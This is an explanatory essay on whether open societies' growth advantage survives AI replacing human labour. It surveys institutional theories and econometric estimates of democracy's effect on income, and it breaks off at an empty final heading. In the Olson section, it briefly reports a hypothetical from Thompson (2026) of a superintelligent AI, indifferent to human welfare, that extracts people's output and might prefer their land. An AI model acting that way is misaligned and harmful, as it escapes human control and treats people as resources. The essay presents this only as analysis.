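# Will liberal institutions keep their growth advantage once AI substitutes for human labour?

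## What is the claim that open societies outgrow closed ones, and why does AI put it in doubt?

Most of the world's richest countries have secure property, free entry into business and politics, a press that can criticise the government, and rulers whom voters can remove. Many economists and political scientists think these liberal institutions raise a country's income per person above what it would otherwise have been. That extra income is the growth advantage. The usual explanation relies heavily on human labour. An economy needs workers who are skilled, healthy and willing, and people are more likely to become so where they can keep what they earn, choose their occupation and send their children to school. If artificial intelligence comes to do most of the work, part of that explanation no longer applies, and it is unclear how much of the advantage would be lost.

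The claim draws on the fact that most of the richest countries are democracies. North, Wallis and Weingast, in *Violence and Social Orders* (2009), listed the thirty countries with the highest income per person in 2000 and checked each one's democracy score. Four of the thirty lived mainly on oil and had the worst scores. Five more were too small to have a score. Of the remaining twenty-one, all but France and Singapore had the top score.

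Between 1950 and 2004, the countries that ended up with incomes above $20,000, excluding oil states, outgrew poorer ones because their economies shrank less often and less severely. In years of growth, the rich countries grew by 3.9 per cent on average and the poorer ones by 5.4 per cent. But the rich countries' economies shrank in 16 per cent of years, by 2.3 per cent on average, while the poorer ones shrank in 34 per cent of years, by 4.9 per cent. Together these averages imply growth of about 2.9 per cent a year for the rich group and 1.9 per cent for the rest. North and colleagues sorted countries by their income near the end of the period, so steady growers were bound to land in the rich group, and the figures cannot show what caused the steadiness. They do show that a theory of the growth advantage mostly has to explain why some countries' economies so rarely shrink.

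### How sharing privileges keeps the peace

North and colleagues begin their answer by asking how armed people manage to stop fighting. If one of two warlords disarms first, the other may kill him, so both stay armed and keep fighting. But they could divide the territory, with each recognising the other's control over the land, labour and trade on his side. Land yields more in peace than in war, and the difference is a rent, meaning income above what it takes to keep a resource in its present use. (Someone who would do a job for as little as $10 an hour but gets $15 earns a rent of $5 an hour.) If the rents from peace are large enough, each warlord can see that the other would lose by attacking, so neither has to rely on the other's good nature.

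A whole society can run on the same principle. The ruling coalition includes generals, priests, merchants and politicians. Each holds a privilege, such as a trading monopoly or control of a court, that is valuable only while the coalition keeps other people out. Kling, in *North, Weingast, and Wallis*, compares this arrangement to a crime syndicate that admits any group capable of organised violence and reserves the best positions for its members. North and colleagues call it a limited access order. They also call it the natural state, because it has been the normal condition of large societies since the first ones formed five to ten thousand years ago. One of the most valuable privileges is the right to form an organisation whose contracts the state will enforce.

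This arrangement requires limits on competition. If anyone could set up a rival trading company, the favoured merchant's rent would disappear, and so would the merchant's reason to support the peace. A ruler who opens up trade therefore loses both income and the rents that held armed people together. The economist Joseph Schumpeter described growth under capitalism as "creative destruction", in which new firms and products keep displacing old ones. In a limited access order, that process threatens public order as well as profits, so the coalition has good reason to stop it.

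In an open access order, anyone who meets a few impersonal requirements may form a company, a party or a church, and the state will enforce its agreements. People chase rents there too, but a visible rent attracts entrants who compete it away. The firms that prosper this year may not be the ones that prospered ten years ago, which makes it hard for politicians to build a lasting coalition out of favours. A single military and police force answers to the politicians, who can lose office. Organisations that do not owe their existence to the government can also resist it when it tries to shut out competitors. Open access orders have many such organisations. Countries with incomes above $20,000 had about 64 trade and business associations per million people, against fewer than 3 in countries below $2,000. North and colleagues estimate that only about 25 countries, with 15 per cent of the world's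 population, were open access orders in 2009.

Before a society can open, it has to meet what they call the doorstep conditions:

1. The law binds members of the elite in their dealings with one another.
2. Organisations, including the state itself, outlive the people who run them. A corporation survives the death of a shareholder, whereas partners must reorganise a partnership when one of them dies.
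3. Political leaders control all the armed forces, so that elites no longer need allies with private armies.

None of these conditions concerns ordinary people. The conditions let powerful strangers deal with each other under general rules. Once they are met, but not before, elites may find it profitable to extend those rules, first among themselves and later to everyone else, though nothing compels them to. Where elites did so, as in Britain, France and the United States in the nineteenth century, it typically took about fifty years.

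### Inclusive and extractive institutions

Acemoglu and Robinson's account in *Why Nations Fail* (2012) is more about theft than war. Inclusive economic institutions, in their terms, give most people secure property, impartial courts, public services and the freedom to start a business or choose a career. Extractive institutions move income from one part of society to another, usually a small elite.

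The phrase "most people" is important here. In 1680 Barbados had about 60,000 inhabitants, of whom almost 39,000 were slaves. The large sugar planters had excellent property rights. They could buy and sell land and human beings and expect a court to uphold the contract, since large planters held twenty-nine of the island's forty posts as judge or justice of the peace. Investors would have rated Barbados highly in a survey, but Acemoglu and Robinson class it as extractive because two-thirds of the population had no schooling, no opportunities and no right to their own labour.

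They apply the same pair of terms to politics. Political institutions are inclusive when they spread power widely and the state is strong enough to enforce the law. Somalia is their example of widely spread power without a strong state. Its clans check each other's power, but only with guns, and no one can keep order.

In this account, inclusive institutions produce growth through technology and education. Newcomers bring better methods to market if incumbents cannot bar them, and parents and governments put money into schooling if skills earn a return. Technology and education also depend on each other. Acemoglu and Robinson write that all the world's technology would be "of little use without workers who knew how to operate it". Hardly anyone would have disputed that in 2012, but AI calls it into question more directly than any other step in the argument.

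Rulers may block reforms that would enrich their country because those reforms also enrich people who may then throw them out. Joseph Mobutu, who ruled Congo from 1965 to 1997, used to rent a Concorde from Air France while his country grew poorer. He might have been richer still if Congo had prospered. Acemoglu (2025), in *Nobel Lecture*, describes the ruler's choice as a bet. In an invented example, an elite takes 10 a year now and would take 14 in the first year of reform. After that, it would have a 20 per cent chance of keeping both power and the 14 a year, and an 80 per cent chance of losing power and falling to 6 a year for good. From the second year on, reform is worth 7.6 a year on average, against a certain 10 without it. An elite that thinks only about this year will reform, but one that values next year's income at more than 62.5 per cent of this year's will refuse. Patience, which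 normally helps investment, therefore makes rulers more hostile to change in this case.

The two accounts sort countries into roughly the same two groups, but they disagree about what rents are for and why elites let go of them. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, in a passage that Econlib (2012) reproduced, saw "no real difference" between extractive and inclusive institutions on the one hand and limited and open access on the other. *Why Nations Fail* treats rents as loot and argues that elites share power when others force them to. North and colleagues think that rents also hold off civil war, and they doubt that elites who open up are giving anything away. In their account, elites first want protection from each other and then discover that wider access suits them.

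That disagreement matters once machines can do the work. If elites opened up because workers, soldiers and taxpayers could force them to, openness depends on those people remaining hard to replace. If elites opened up to protect themselves from one another, they would still want courts that bind their rivals in an automated economy, but they might see no reason to let anyone else use those courts.

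### Democracy is only one part of this

Most statistical studies of whether open societies grow faster compare democracies with non-democracies, but neither account is mainly about democracy.

North and colleagues used a democracy score from the Polity IV data set, which runs from 0 to 10. It reflects how competitive political participation is, how openly a country recruits its chief executive, and what limits the chief executive faces. It does not measure whether a person without connections can register a company, or win a lawsuit against someone who has them. Singapore ranked seventh in the world for income in 2000 and 109th for democracy. South Korea's first decades of fast growth came under authoritarian presidents, Syngman Rhee and then Park Chung-Hee, but the country had private property and a market economy, and the state invested heavily in schools. By the late 1990s South Korea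 was about ten times as rich as North Korea. Acemoglu and Robinson count South Korea's economic institutions as inclusive. They also argue that inclusive economic institutions do not coexist for long with extractive political ones, and South Korea did become a democracy.

Mismatches also occur in the other direction, since many limited access orders hold elections. North and colleagues argue that an election works differently where the government decides who may organise, because an opposition that needs permission to raise money or found a newspaper poses little threat.

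A country that begins to hold competitive elections has changed one part of its liberal institutions, and possibly not the part that matters most for growth. Free entry and fair courts may still raise growth even if a study finds that democracy has little effect. If the study finds a large effect, it may come partly from courts that improved at the same time. In his lecture, Acemoglu uses the World Bank's Rule of Law index, which covers contract enforcement, property rights, the police and the courts. This index is closer to what the theories are about, although it barely covers who can stand for office.

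### Where AI comes in

A ruler could draw revenue from data centres by taking a share of what foreign companies pay to run AI models there. The sites need electricity, cooling, chips and some technicians, whom the ruler can hire abroad. Schools and clinics would cost this ruler money and add almost nothing to revenue. A neighbour who lives on taxes from factories and offices would lose income by leaving the population illiterate or ill, whereas the ruler with the data centres would lose almost nothing and might even feel safer. Friedrich von Gentz, a nineteenth-century Habsburg official, did not want the masses to become well-off and independent, asking, "How could we otherwise rule over them?"

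The example is deliberately stark, and a ruler's need for labour has not always been good for the labourers. Planters in Barbados badly needed workers and enslaved them. Acemoglu recounts that colonists in nineteenth-century South Africa took land from successful Black farmers, partly because people who could live off their own farms would not work for low wages on white-owned farms or in the mines. The argument that rulers have to treat workers well is strongest where the work takes skill and initiative, which are hard to obtain by force.

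The other qualification is that even the ruler with the data centres wants the credible commitment that liberal institutions provide, meaning a promise that investors believe because the ruler cannot easily break it. Without one, companies will not put billions into buildings that the government might seize next year. Independent courts help make the promise credible, and they would help just as much if the country had no workers. How much of the growth advantage could survive therefore depends on how much of it comes from reasons like this one rather than from labour.

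"Will the advantage last?" turns out to be three questions:

1. Do open institutions still raise output?
2. Do those in power still gain by keeping them?
3. Does faster growth still make a political order prevail over its rivals?

The answers can differ. Open institutions might go on raising output, because free entry and open criticism help a country find good uses for its machines, while the people in power decide they would be better off without those institutions. Mobutu turned down growth even when he still depended on human labour. Or open countries might stay open and grow faster, while closed countries stay closed. Two centuries after the first societies opened, North and colleagues still placed 85 per cent of the world's population in limited access orders, so faster growth has, at best, spread open institutions slowly.

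Each answer also depends on how far AI and machines replace human labour. Under partial substitution, AI does some tasks and people do the rest. The remaining human tasks can even become more valuable, because they limit how much the machines can add to output. A ruler would then still want skilled citizens, though perhaps fewer of them. Under full substitution, extra workers would add almost nothing to output. This would require artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically valuable work, along with robots for the physical jobs. The labour share, which is the part of national income paid for human work, would then fall towards zero, and the case for liberal institutions could no longer rest on the need for workers.

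Acemoglu's lecture considers partial substitution, under which AI could make institutions matter more. Companies can design AI to make workers more productive or to replace them, and he thinks they sometimes automate jobs that people still do better. Their choice depends on who has power and on what AI's developers believe. He describes AI as a possible critical juncture, a disruption in which small differences between countries' institutions grow into large differences in income, as happened when industrial technology spread in the nineteenth century. If he is right, the growth advantage of open societies could widen for a while. But the better path in his framework is for AI to make workers more productive, so the framework offers little guidance for a world that needs hardly any workers.

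As of late 2026, AI has partly replaced human labour. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, are improving fast. But pay and benefits make up roughly half of national income in the United States, so the economy clearly still needs people. Any conclusion about full substitution depends on a change that has not yet happened.

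## How large is the growth advantage of democracies?

According to the best-known estimate, a country that becomes a democracy is about 20 per cent richer after 25 years than it would otherwise have been, which is roughly 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year. A recession or a jump in export prices can move output by several times as much in a single year, so an effect of this size is hard to detect even if it is real. The true effect is probably somewhat smaller, and it is unclear whether democracies have kept any advantage since 2000.

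All of these estimates are for democracy alone. Researchers can usually date a country's first free elections, but courts and the rules for starting a business tend to change too gradually for that.

### Comparing countries with their own past

In *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues classed each of 175 countries as a democracy or a non-democracy in each year from 1960 to 2010. A country normally counted as a democracy if it had a positive Polity IV score and if Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, rated it at least partially free. Requiring both sources to agree made it less likely that an error in one would be recorded as a change of regime. The researchers found 122 moves to democracy and 71 away from it. Democracies made up 31.5 per cent of countries in 1960 and 64.1 per cent in 2010.

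Democracies differ from dictatorships in many ways besides how they choose their rulers, so Acemoglu and colleagues compared each country with its own past, testing whether its income rose relative to incomes elsewhere after it became democratic. GDP per person tends to dip shortly before a country democratises. Comparing income levels before and after may therefore understate democracy's benefit, because the recession's effects can linger, while comparing growth rates may overstate it by including a recovery that would have happened anyway. Acemoglu and colleagues suspect that this is why earlier studies of growth rates tended to find a benefit, while studies of income levels generally found none.

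Their solution was to compare countries whose GDP had recently followed similar paths. The main version of their model looks like this:

log GDP this year = β × democracy + γ₁ × log GDP one year ago + … + γ₄ × log GDP four years ago + country term + year term + error

The country term absorbs a country's permanent features, such as its geography, and the year term absorbs world booms and slumps. β is the immediate effect of being a democracy. The γ terms add up to the share of any gain that persists from one year to the next. Each year of democracy adds β to what remains of earlier gains, and the total eventually levels off at β ÷ (1 − γ₁ − γ₂ − γ₃ − γ₄).

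The economist Yusuke Narita, whose own results point the other way, reproduced the finding in *Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century* (2025). Narita extended the model to 2020 and obtained a β of 1.16 per cent and a persistence of 0.96. Dividing β by one minus the persistence (1.16/0.04) gives a long-run gain of about 29 per cent, of which about 23 per cent arrives within 25 years. This division makes the result very sensitive to persistence. With the same β and a persistence of 0.94, the long-run gain would be only 19 per cent.

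Acemoglu and colleagues also tried a method that makes fewer assumptions about how GDP moves over time. They estimated how likely each country was to democratise, given its recent GDP, and used those probabilities to make the countries that democratised comparable with those that did not. Income rose gradually after democratisation and ended up 20 to 25 per cent higher.

They were less sure how democracy produces the gain. New democracies appeared to invest more, carry out more economic reforms, provide more schooling and health care, and suffer less unrest. The gain did not depend on how rich a country was to begin with, but it was larger where more people had secondary education. The link with education may mean that democracy raises growth partly through skilled workers, whose work AI might replace.

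Acemoglu and colleagues' measure of democracy covers elections, limits on the executive and, to a lesser extent, civil rights. They point out that democratisation by this measure would bring North Korea closer to the average electoral democracy in their data, but would not turn it into South Korea. The electoral democracies in their data include Bangladesh, Indonesia, Kyrgyzstan and Nepal.

### When a crisis brings down a dictatorship

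The model can adjust for a recession that already appears in the GDP figures, but not for events that affect both the regime and the economy's future. For example, a military government might fall during a debt crisis, after which foreign creditors forgive part of the debt. If the country becomes a democracy and then grows quickly, the debt relief may have caused most of that growth. Another country with the same recent GDP but no debt relief would be a poor comparison.

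To deal with this, Acemoglu and colleagues used an instrument, meaning something that affects growth only by making democracy more likely. Democracy often spreads in regional waves. When several neighbouring dictatorships with similar political histories collapse, the next one is more likely to collapse too, even if its own economy is healthy. They counted only the part of each country's democratisation that they could predict from the regional wave. Their preferred estimate was a gain of about 25 per cent after 25 years, close to the results of the other methods.

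Neighbours share economic shocks as well as revolutions, though. Acemoglu and colleagues tried to separate the two by controlling for regional economic conditions and trade, but Narita's extension to 2020 suggests that the instrument is fragile. His estimates of the gain after 25 years ranged from about 26 to 72 per cent, depending on the other controls he used. When he started the data in 1980 instead of 1960, eight of nine versions implied that democracy more than doubles income within 25 years, which is hard to believe. The regional waves probably bring other changes too, so the original 25 per cent supports the main result less strongly than it first appears to.

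Another objection is that the model assumes democracy has the same effect everywhere. When the economist Markus Eberhardt let the effect differ between countries, he found an average gain of about 10 per cent.

### Has the advantage reversed since 2000?

Narita and Sudo (2021) argued in *The Curse of Democracy* that democracy has slowed growth in this century. They related each country's level of democracy in 2000 to its economic growth from 2001 to 2019, rather than following countries before and after a change of regime.

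Their instruments were five sets of facts about history and geography:

- how often European settlers died in a colony
- how densely people lived there in the 1500s
- whether its legal system came from Britain
- how many people speak English or another major Western European language
- which crops and minerals the country produces

Settler deaths, for example, are supposed to matter because Europeans settled where they could survive, and they set up institutions there that protected individual liberties. Elsewhere they set up institutions to extract wealth, and both kinds tended to last.

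In the median of the five estimates, a country that was one standard deviation more democratic, about the difference between Mexico and Denmark, grew 2 percentage points a year more slowly. In the later version of the paper, which Narita wrote alone, the figure is 2.2 points. This is a very large effect. The United States and China are three standard deviations apart, so their political systems alone would account for a difference of 6.6 points a year, compared with China's average growth of 8.7 per cent over the period.

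The size of the effect hardly changed between the two versions, but the explanation did. In 2021, Narita and Sudo attributed the slower growth to lower investment and trade. They ruled out productivity and thought that school enrolment and research spending mattered less. By 2025, Narita reported that productivity, research spending and school enrolment all grew more slowly in democracies, and he linked the slowdown to populism and protectionism. The enrolment result may mean little, since enrolment cannot grow fast in a country where almost every child already goes to school.

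The instruments are a more serious problem because settler deaths and legal origins may have shaped not just elections but also courts, property rights and trade links, which could affect growth directly. Narita accepts that none of the instruments is ideal, but argues that they have different flaws and still give similar answers. However, most of them also reflect how much Western Europe influenced a country, which differs greatly between continents. When he used all the instruments together and compared countries only within continents, the estimate fell from 2.1 points to 1.1. Some of democracy's apparent harm to growth may therefore reflect Asia growing quickly for other reasons.

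Narita also weighted countries by GDP, so the United States and China counted for far more than most others. With equal weights, the estimate from all the instruments shrank to 1.3 points but remained negative. It also persisted when he allowed for the tendency of poorer countries to grow faster.

Autocracies may exaggerate their growth, so he repeated the exercise with satellite measurements of light at night, which governments cannot easily falsify. The median result for 2001 to 2013 was similar, with light growing 2.3 points a year more slowly for each standard deviation of democracy. Using all the instruments together gave a slowdown of 2.0 points, but this fell to 0.5 when he left out the United States and China. The standard error of that last estimate, which measures how far chance could have moved it, was also 0.5. The true value usually lies within about two standard errors of an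 estimate, so this one is indistinguishable from zero. However, weighting countries equally gave a slowdown of 2.9 points, even though the United States and China then counted as just two of 71 countries, so the check is inconclusive.

Narita does not think his finding contradicts that of Acemoglu and colleagues. Established democracies could have grown more slowly than China and Vietnam while dictatorships still gained by becoming democratic. To test whether they did gain, he ran the before-and-after model on 2001 to 2020 alone. The estimated long-run effect was −2 per cent, with a standard error of 7. A method that corrects for a bias in short data series gave 1.5 per cent with a standard error of 11, which is consistent with anything from a loss of 20 per cent to a gain of 23 per cent. Two decades with few regime changes provide too little data to show whether democratisation still brings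 economic gains.

### The cost of stopping halfway

Dividing countries into only democracies and non-democracies hides a difference that may be larger than the one between those two groups. In *The Political U*, Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio (2026) sorted about 170 countries from 1960 to 2024 into democracies, autocracies and hybrid regimes, which mix elections with authoritarian rule. They defined democracy more strictly than Acemoglu and colleagues did. Their hybrids included 31 per cent of the cases that Acemoglu and colleagues had counted as democratic and 48 per cent of those counted as non-democratic.

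Campos and colleagues then used the same kind of model to compare democracies and autocracies with hybrid regimes. In their preferred version, a permanent move from a hybrid regime to democracy raises income by 24.1 per cent in the long run, and one to autocracy raises it by 18.1 per cent. (Their text swaps these two figures, but their table reports them correctly.) After 25 years, the gains are 17 per cent for democracy and 13 per cent for autocracy.

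Their explanation depends on who is harmed when politicians take too much. A secure autocrat loses revenue if the economy shrinks, and an elected government can lose office. In a hybrid regime, several powerful groups may each take what they can while they can, because most of the damage will fall on the others. Investors also have little reason to trust rules that officials don't follow.

Frequent upheaval does not seem to fully explain why hybrid regimes do badly. The average hybrid regime lasts about 15 years, compared with 17 for the average autocracy. When Campos and colleagues excluded the years around each regime change, democracies still did better than hybrids, although the lead of autocracies over hybrids became less certain.

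Campos and colleagues also looked at what happened to countries that left autocracy. Those that became full democracies within five years gained, and those that stalled as hybrids lost. They acknowledge that sorting countries by what happened afterwards may bias the result. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of democracy, since a growing economy may have helped the successful countries complete the change.

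For a government considering whether to abandon democracy altogether, the relevant number is the 6-point gap between 24.1 and 18.1, which is almost certainly indistinguishable from zero. The two estimates have standard errors of 10.2 and 9.4, so the gap would have a standard error of about 14 if they were independent. They are correlated because both are measured against the same group of hybrids, and this makes the gap more precise. But the correlation would have to exceed 0.95 for a 6-point gap to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

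Which of the two comes out ahead also depends on the details of the model. When Campos and colleagues controlled for eight years of past GDP instead of four, autocracy led by 25.1 per cent to 22.6. When they used four years and another estimation method, democracy led by 18.7 per cent to 8.1. The data contain hardly any direct comparisons that could settle the matter, because only seven of the 433 regime changes went straight from autocracy to democracy and none went the other way.

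Campos and colleagues do not conclude that autocracy is as good a bet as democracy, because autocracies don't last as long, and many countries that move from a hybrid regime to autocracy move back before they see much of the gain. Still, their results suggest that part of democracy's apparent advantage over dictatorship came from the poor performance of hybrid regimes.

### What if autocracies exaggerate their growth?

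GDP figures come from governments, and autocrats have the motive and the means to inflate them. The economist Luis Martínez compared official growth with the growth of light at night and, according to Campos and colleagues, found that autocracies may overstate their growth substantially.

Small exaggerations of annual growth compound into large errors in GDP. Suppose an autocracy grows by 3 per cent a year but reports 4 per cent. After 25 years, its official GDP will be 27 per cent too high, an error larger than the estimated benefit of democracy. If the country then democratises and starts to report honestly, its growth will appear to slow even if its true growth rate is unchanged. Exaggeration by autocracies therefore tends to make democracy look less beneficial than it is.

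Exaggerated official figures might also explain why autocracies appear to do better than hybrid regimes. Campos and colleagues checked this with night-time lights for 1992 to 2018, and autocracies were still brighter than comparable hybrids. They suggest that hybrid governments may exaggerate more than autocracies, since they have to impress voters as well as foreign lenders. Democracies were much brighter than autocracies in the simpler comparisons, but most of that gap disappeared after controlling for colonial history and income in 1960. With the most detailed controls, autocracies came out ahead. This check compares different countries rather than the same country before and after its regime changed, so it is weaker evidence than their main results.

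### How small an effect could the data reveal?

More than 1,100 studies since 2000 have used data from many countries to look for effects of democracy. In *What Can We Learn about the Effects of Democracy Using Cross-National Data?*, Doucette (2024) asked whether such studies could detect an effect on income if there was one.

He took real GDP records for about 180 countries from 1800 to 2015 and paired each with the political history of a randomly chosen country, so Sweden's income might be paired with Bolivia's changes of regime. This removed any true connection between democracy and income but kept the booms, wars and long stagnations that make real data hard to interpret. He then raised income by a known amount in every democratic year and ran the standard analysis to see whether it detected the change. He did this 10,000 times for each size of effect.

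By convention, a study should have at least 80 per cent power, meaning that it would detect a real effect at least four times out of five. Doucette found that the standard analysis would reach that level only if democracy made countries about 16 per cent richer, or 24 per cent richer if the analysis had data for only 75 countries.

Doucette's percentages are averages over all democratic years, including the early years, when little of the gain has arrived. He converts the 20 per cent that Acemoglu and colleagues found to about 15 per cent on this basis, slightly less than a typical study could reliably detect. He also ran 2,400 versions of the analysis on the real data, varying the measure of democracy, the period, the regions and the control variables. The average estimate was that democracies were 9 per cent richer, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 5 to 13 per cent.

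The 9 per cent may be too low. The regressions behind it do not control for past GDP, so the recessions that often come before democratisation can pull the estimates down. Doucette also ran versions that control for the previous year's income. In those, democracies grew 0.4 percentage points a year faster, but a study could reliably detect only an effect of at least 0.5 points. Acemoglu and colleagues' model includes more of each country's history than either set of regressions, so Doucette's thresholds are only a rough guide to what it can detect.

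Low power also inflates published results. When data are noisy, an estimate usually has to be large to be statistically significant, and significant results are more likely to be published. If the true effect were 12 per cent, Doucette's simulated studies that found a significant effect would overstate it by about 22 per cent on average, giving an estimate close to 15 per cent. That is almost exactly the average effect he derives from the work of Acemoglu and colleagues. The match may be a coincidence, but it shows how a careful study could arrive at their number when the true effect was a few percentage points lower.

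The problem is worse for the finding that democracy helps more where people are better educated, because testing it requires estimating the difference between two effects, which is much noisier than estimating either one. Doucette simulated this by dividing countries into two groups at random. Even in the most extreme case, where democracy did nothing in one group and raised income by about twice the 16 per cent average in the other, the standard analysis did not reach 80 per cent power.

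The difference that Acemoglu and colleagues found is therefore weak evidence, even if it passed the usual test of significance. Countries with more secondary schooling also differ in other ways that might help democracy succeed, such as having better-run governments. Acemoglu and colleagues also found that the gain does not depend on a country's initial income, but this finding is no more secure, because a study with so little power could easily have missed a difference. We cannot learn from comparisons between countries how much of democracy's advantage depends on skilled workers.

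### How much is there to lose?

The main before-and-after estimates are easier to compare when they cover similar lengths of time. Doucette's average of 9 per cent corresponds to a gain of about 13 per cent after 20 years of democracy.

| Estimate | Democracies compared with | Gain in income per person |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues, 1960–2010 | non-democracies | about 20% after 25 years |
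| Narita's extension of their model, 1960–2020 | non-democracies | 23% after 25 years |
| Narita's extension, 2001–2020 only | non-democracies | −2% after 25 years, very uncertain |
| Doucette's average, various periods | non-democracies | about 13% after 20 years |
| Campos and colleagues, 1960–2024 | hybrid regimes | 17% after 25 years |
| Campos and colleagues, 1960–2024 | autocracies | 4% after 25 years, very uncertain |

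A gain of 10 to 15 per cent in income per person after 25 years seems the most reasonable estimate. Allowing for the recession before democratisation improves on earlier work, and the result holds with another decade of data. But published estimates from noisy data tend to be too high, and Eberhardt's average was only half as large. Exaggerated GDP figures in autocracies, on the other hand, make democracies' advantage look smaller than it is, by an unknown amount. The estimated gain is equivalent to 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points of extra growth a year. In a country with an income of $30,000 per person, it would be worth $3,000 to $4,500 per person each year by the end of the period.

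That range describes the past six decades as a whole. The evidence since 2000 is compatible with no advantage, and the advantage over full autocracies may always have been small. But every democracy that lost that status in Campos and colleagues' data became a hybrid regime first. If their estimates are right, a country that makes this change would be about 15 per cent poorer after 25 years than if it had remained a democracy. It might recover some of the loss by becoming a stable autocracy, but many autocracies do not last long enough for that.

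The loss could be much greater if secure property rights, fair courts and free entry into business disappeared along with fair elections. The before-and-after studies mostly measure the effects of changes in elections and limits on the executive, so they don't estimate the effect of losing these other institutions. The tenfold income gap between the two Koreas, which began to open under the South's authoritarian presidents, suggests how large the loss might be in an extreme case.

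## Why did rulers need productive citizens, and what changes when they do not?

Rulers have depended on their subjects for taxes, skilled work and military service, and have had reason to fear revolt. Economists and historians have used each of these facts to explain why rulers gave up some power, or at least spent money on the public. These explanations rest on quite different evidence and only some of them are about labour, although they are often combined into a single story in which rulers shared power because they could not do without the people.

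### Why a bandit might build roads

In the 1920s, warlords controlled much of China. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, was known for using his army against bandits, and most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits even though warlords taxed heavily. Olson (1993) thought they had good reason in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*. A roving bandit takes everything, because anything he leaves will go to the next gang, so people have little reason to plant or build. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can take part of the harvest every year. He gets more in the long run if he leaves people enough to make work worthwhile, and he will pay for roads or flood defences if they add enough to the harvest.

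How much a new road must add to national income before a ruler will pay for it depends on his share of that income. Suppose he collects a third of it in tax. He gets back a third of whatever the road adds, so he stops spending when an extra dollar adds less than three dollars to national income. A road that added $2.50 for every dollar it cost would make the country richer, but he would not build it. Olson calls the ruler's stake in total output an "encompassing interest". A ruler with a larger stake gains more from making the country productive.

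A voting majority has a larger stake in national income than an autocrat does, because its members also earn money in the market. Suppose an autocrat takes a third of national income in tax, and collecting one more dollar would shrink that income by three dollars. He would gain a dollar and lose a dollar of other tax revenue, so he would break even. A majority that also earned a third of national income in wages and profits would lose another dollar in earnings, so it would choose a lower tax rate. McGuire and Olson (1996) proved in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* that such a majority always redistributes less to itself than an autocrat would. If it earns a large enough share of market income, it redistributes nothing to itself and provides the ideal level of public services.

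This argument for democracy depends on where the majority gets its income. If machines did the work and a small minority owned them, most voters would earn almost nothing in the market. By Olson's arithmetic, they would want the same tax rate as the autocrat, because a fall in output would hurt them, too, only by reducing tax revenue. Voters who owned shares in the machines would still have a reason to want a lower rate.

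Olson's evidence is mostly broad history. Civilisation advanced for thousands of years under rulers who took as much as they could, including the Bourbon kings of France and the Habsburg kings of Spain. He also argues that autocracies seldom do well for more than a generation or two, partly because a ruler who expects to be gone next year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would yield by then. A patient ruler has a different problem. He cannot prove that he is patient, because no court can hold him to his word. Olson found no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who respected their subjects' property and contracts.

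The theory explains Mobutu less well, since he had a large stake in Congo's output but let the country grow poorer. It leaves out the risk that growth itself will put the ruler out of power.

In Olson's theory, a ruler protects whatever produces his income, which need not be people. Olson compares the stationary bandit to a rancher who protects his cattle and gives them water. If most of the ruler's income came from machines, the same interest would lead him to look after power stations and data cables. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) applies the argument to a superintelligent AI that cares nothing for human welfare and that people cannot escape. A patient AI of this kind would take only part of what people produce, because taking more now would leave less to take later. People are safe in this scenario only as long as their output is worth having. An AI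 that could make the same things more cheaply itself might value the land they live on more than their output.

### Did rulers pay for soldiers with rights?

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European rulers built tax offices and bureaucracies largely to pay for wars. People who had money or men to offer could bargain, and some won a say in how the state taxed and spent. Tilly did not think war always had this effect. In Russia, where there was less trade to tax, rulers took men and grain from peasants by force.

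In a more recent version of the argument, which concerns mass armies, the economists Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni argue that as states moved from mercenaries to conscripts from the late eighteenth century, elites had to make ordinary people willing to fight. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017), elites did so by providing public services, taking less for themselves and encouraging a shared national identity.

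Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, tested why armies grew. They collected the army sizes of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000 and looked for jumps at three dates:

- 1789, when the French Revolution began and, in the usual account, produced the idea of a nation in arms
- 1859, when France made the first major use of railways in a war
- 1970, around when cruise missiles became practical

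In the thirteen countries that Onorato and colleagues studied, armies grew sharply after 1859 and shrank after 1970, but their size did not clearly change after 1789. The researchers think food limited earlier armies, which lived off the land they marched through. An army of millions would soon have starved. Railways could carry enough food for such an army, and some states eventually put a tenth of their population in uniform. Guided weapons later let a state destroy distant targets with far fewer soldiers. The evidence is better for railways than for missiles. Governments generally did not build extra track because they expected war, but the countries that bought missiles may have been planning smaller armies anyway.

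Technology had greatly reduced rulers' need for mass armies decades before modern AI, yet by Acemoglu and colleagues' count, the proportion of countries that were democracies doubled between 1960 and 2010. That need therefore cannot have been essential to democracy's spread. It may still have led rulers to grant rights in earlier periods, although they could also force people to serve, as Napoleon did. *Drafting the Great Army*, a study of conscription under his rule, describes how the state forced tens of thousands of civilians into the army every year, and how widespread draft dodging soon hindered his plans.

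### Why employers paid for schools

Employers also had reasons to want better-educated workers. Galor and Moav argue in *Das Human-Kapital* (2006) that factory owners supported public education to protect their profits. As owners accumulated machines, each additional one added less to output unless workers had the skills to use it, so owners were willing to help pay for schooling. In an earlier version of the paper, Galor and Moav add that capitalists had this incentive even though mass education would eventually remove their own families from the top of society.

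The direct evidence is fairly thin. Galor and Moav point to the pattern of votes on England's education reform of 1902, but many working men could vote by then, so politicians may have been responding to them and not to their employers. Evidence from the United States is stronger. *Inequality in Land Ownership, the Emergence of Human Capital Promoting Institutions* (Galor, Moav and Vollrath, 2008) found that places where a few people owned much of the land spent less on schools in the early twentieth century, as one would expect if landowners gained little from educating their field hands.

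Even if the theory explains why rulers provide schools, it does not explain why they grant the vote, since rulers who need skilled workers may educate them and still keep all the power. South Korea's authoritarian governments invested heavily in education. In Indonesia after 1965, the strength of rural communists pushed the government to make major educational reforms, and the regime then lasted for decades without democracy.

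AI nonetheless affects this theory more directly than the others. In Galor and Moav's account, capitalists paid for schools because machines and skilled workers were complements, so more of one made the other more valuable. AI that did the skilled work itself would be a substitute for those workers, and employers would lose their reason to pay for schools.

### Votes under threat of revolt

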